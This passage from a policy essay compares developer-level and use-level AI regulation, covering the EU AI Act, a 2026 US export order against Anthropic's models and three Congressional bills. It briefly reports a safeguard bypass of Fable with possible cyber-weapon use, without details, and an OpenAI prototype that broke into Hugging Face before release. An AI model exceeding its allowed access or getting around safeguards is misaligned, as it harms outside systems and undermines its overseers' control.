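The European Union already regulates both AI uses and AI developers, much as it has separate laws for chemical products and chemical sites. Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" based on its purpose, such as choosing job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. Its rules for models with "systemic risk" apply whatever the model is for. When deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, officials may consider its reach as well as its training computation. The Act presumes that reach is large once the model is available to 10,000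 registered business users in the EU. A hiring tool built on a frontier model can therefore fall under the high-risk rules while the model itself falls under the systemic-risk rules.

Rules for how AI is used can also be badly designed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against calling a whole field such as insurance high-risk, because the field includes both decisions about people's claims and software that only reads scanned forms.

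### The June 2026 order

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

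The two sides disagreed about the danger. A company both trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the method could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. Officials called export controls "a last resort", while nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift them, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

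The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Just Security, Commerce had sent exporters letters of this kind before, but never one so broad. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers send requests to the company's computers and never receive the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered this kind of use.

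About two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

The order shows both the advantage and the weakness of controlling AI at the developer. One letter was enough because the weights were on one company's computers. It would have achieved little against a model with public weights, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But as Anthropic described it, the order let the company's American staff keep using both models, so it restricted customers far more than work at the developer. Rozenshtein points out that it may have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

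The June directive also came without published standards. An executive order earlier in the year had ruled out compulsory licences for frontier models, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive the system that the order had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the government's "voluntary" framework for testing models became a licensing system in practice. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. With a published list of chemicals, even a badly drawn one, a factory owner can find out whether the rules apply.

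### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Other main provisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
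| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

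All three bills mainly regulate developers. When two Republican congressmen introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, one said it focused only on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). American regulators already cover many uses of AI. For example, the rules for medical devices apply whether or not a device contains AI. If any of the bills passed, the United States would have rules for both uses and developers, although nobody designed them as a single system.

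The SAFE AI Act fits the mixed answer best because its evaluators would test models before a company uses them internally as well as before release. The MONITOR Act would require a licence only for release, which comes after the period in which OpenAI's prototype broke into Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. OSHA took five times as long after Bhopal, but AI models change much faster than chemical plants.

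None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, called that bill "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress had passed a weak federal law with that clause, the states could not have filled the gap with their own rules for developers.

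### Would stricter rules create single points of failure?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to controlling AI at the developer mainly because it can leave everyone dependent on a few companies. They call policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation", including export controls, licences and bans on publishing weights. If many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as computer worms exploited Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping models secret may also neglect its other defences and be unprepared if someone steals the weights. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers can study those models closely.

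Government control can also become a single point of failure. Every customer of the two models lost access within hours of the June order, including people who used them to defend computer networks. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, so one official's judgement about one company determined which models everyone could use.

More competition among developers protects customers from a flaw in a shared model, but it also creates more places where an accident can start. If each developer has an independent 1% chance a year of a serious accident with an unreleased model, the chance of at least one such accident is about 3% a year with three developers and 26% with 30.

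Regulating developers also does not require limiting their number. A government can inspect every chemical plant above a threshold without capping the number of plants. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work in roughly this way, while the MONITOR Act's approvals are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Either could still push out small developers if compliance is expensive. Congress could reduce that problem by paying for the evaluators and setting the threshold high enough to exclude companies whose models are well behind the frontier.
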